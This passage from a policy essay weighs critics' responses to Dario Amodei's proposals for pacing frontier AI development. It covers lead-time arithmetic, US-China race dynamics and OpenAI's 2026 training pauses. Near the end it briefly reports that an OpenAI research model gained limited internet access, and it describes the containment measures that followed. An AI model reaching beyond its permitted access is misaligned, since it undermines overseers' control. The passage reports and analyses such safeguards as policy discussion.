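Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. He believes that getting the risk very low would take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If the safety work took five years, for example, a seven-month lead would be enough only if 88% of Chinese progress came from American companies. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown between states. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

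The statistician Olle Häggström is harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop. He had taken the first essay as a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but after reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

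Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly because they differ on how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of work on current models would solve most of it, a lead somewhat longer than today's would be enough, and keeping China behind would make sense as a safety policy. If the work takes a decade, no realistic lead is long enough, and measures that make China less willing to negotiate could lose more time than they gain. Researchers can't settle this by measuring capabilities, which shows how long a lead lasts but not how long safety research takes.

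Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies set the pace of AI development. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing it, and that each of its proposals would benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires them, while an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its engineers' pay may soon apply for a job there. The criticism is strongest against voluntary arrangements. Amodei asks governments to make evaluators mandatory, which would help, though a law wouldn't remove the difference in pay.

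### Whether slowing down helps China

Other critics think Amodei would slow American companies too much. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that there are two ways to win in AI, creating the open-weight model everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both. He says China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. President Trump responded to the first essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), but the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei within a day.

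Downloads measure how widely people use a model, whereas pacing would use up a lead in capability. A country can fall behind in adoption while its best closed models stay months ahead. Leavy's worry about superintelligence is more serious. If a small lead at the critical moment decides everything, using up the whole lead beforehand is reckless, and the leader should keep some of it. But the same assumption makes an unsafe first system far more dangerous, so it is also a reason to be careful.

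Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland's figures support him on the 14-day wait, which would set the United States back about a month at most. They give much less support to a year-long slowdown.

### Whether seeking a lead feeds the race

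Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he questions what a lead is supposed to achieve. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to produce drones, and it can lead in cyberattacks while trailing in robotics. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, in arguments about China, that it will stay under the control of the state that builds it.

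His main worry is how Chinese leaders would see a large American lead. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In the race model, this amounts to a rise in enmity. If the United States doubled its lead but also doubled the enmity, Δ / e would stay the same, and the leader would have no more room for safety than before.

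The reaction to the first essay fits this worry. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides pacing, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development. Chinese officials would probably object to export controls however Amodei framed them, so their anger doesn't show that they would have welcomed a plan without controls.

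Companies can also intensify a race among themselves. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead because he thinks competitors copy a leader's safety practices more quickly, an effect he calls a "race to the top". He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place, and that its current strategy pushes others to race towards superintelligence too.

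### What companies have done with the time so far

The best evidence of what a leading company does during a pause comes from OpenAI in 2026. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause from 20 September to 1 October. This pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

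As a result, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Most of these measures are meant to contain a misbehaving model. Amodei wants a year or two for the slower work of finding out why models misbehave and training them not to.

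OpenAI began both pauses after a failure, not because it judged that it had months to spare. Together they lasted less than four weeks, at most about as long as its September lead over Anthropic, and the time lost was shorter because the first pause covered only some of the training. The pauses show that a company in a close race will stop briefly after a failure, but they are weak evidence that one would give up a lead it could keep.

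A long pause can also gain very little time. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In the catch-up formula, this is equivalent to Anthropic running at about 94% of full speed for six weeks. The gain is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements in the next run. The 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic kept it up, because it limits the research itself.

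### Agreement between states

If both countries slowed down together, the leader could delay without giving up its lead. With both at half speed, the gap would stay at seven months of full-speed progress, and each month of the agreement would add half a month of delay. The follower's lag would grow from seven months to 14, because it would need twice as long to make the same progress.

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing won't accept a pacing agreement that fixes it in second place permanently. He thinks the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown on both sides. Anthropic also expects talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage. On this view, a lead is more valuable for bargaining than for the extra months it gives for safety work. But China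 might respond to the threat by racing harder, as Bauschard fears.

The two governments have started with a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced it after a state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should remain under human control. A hotline could help prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. A slowdown would require each side to check how the other uses its chips, including for research inside companies, which is much harder to see than a finished model.
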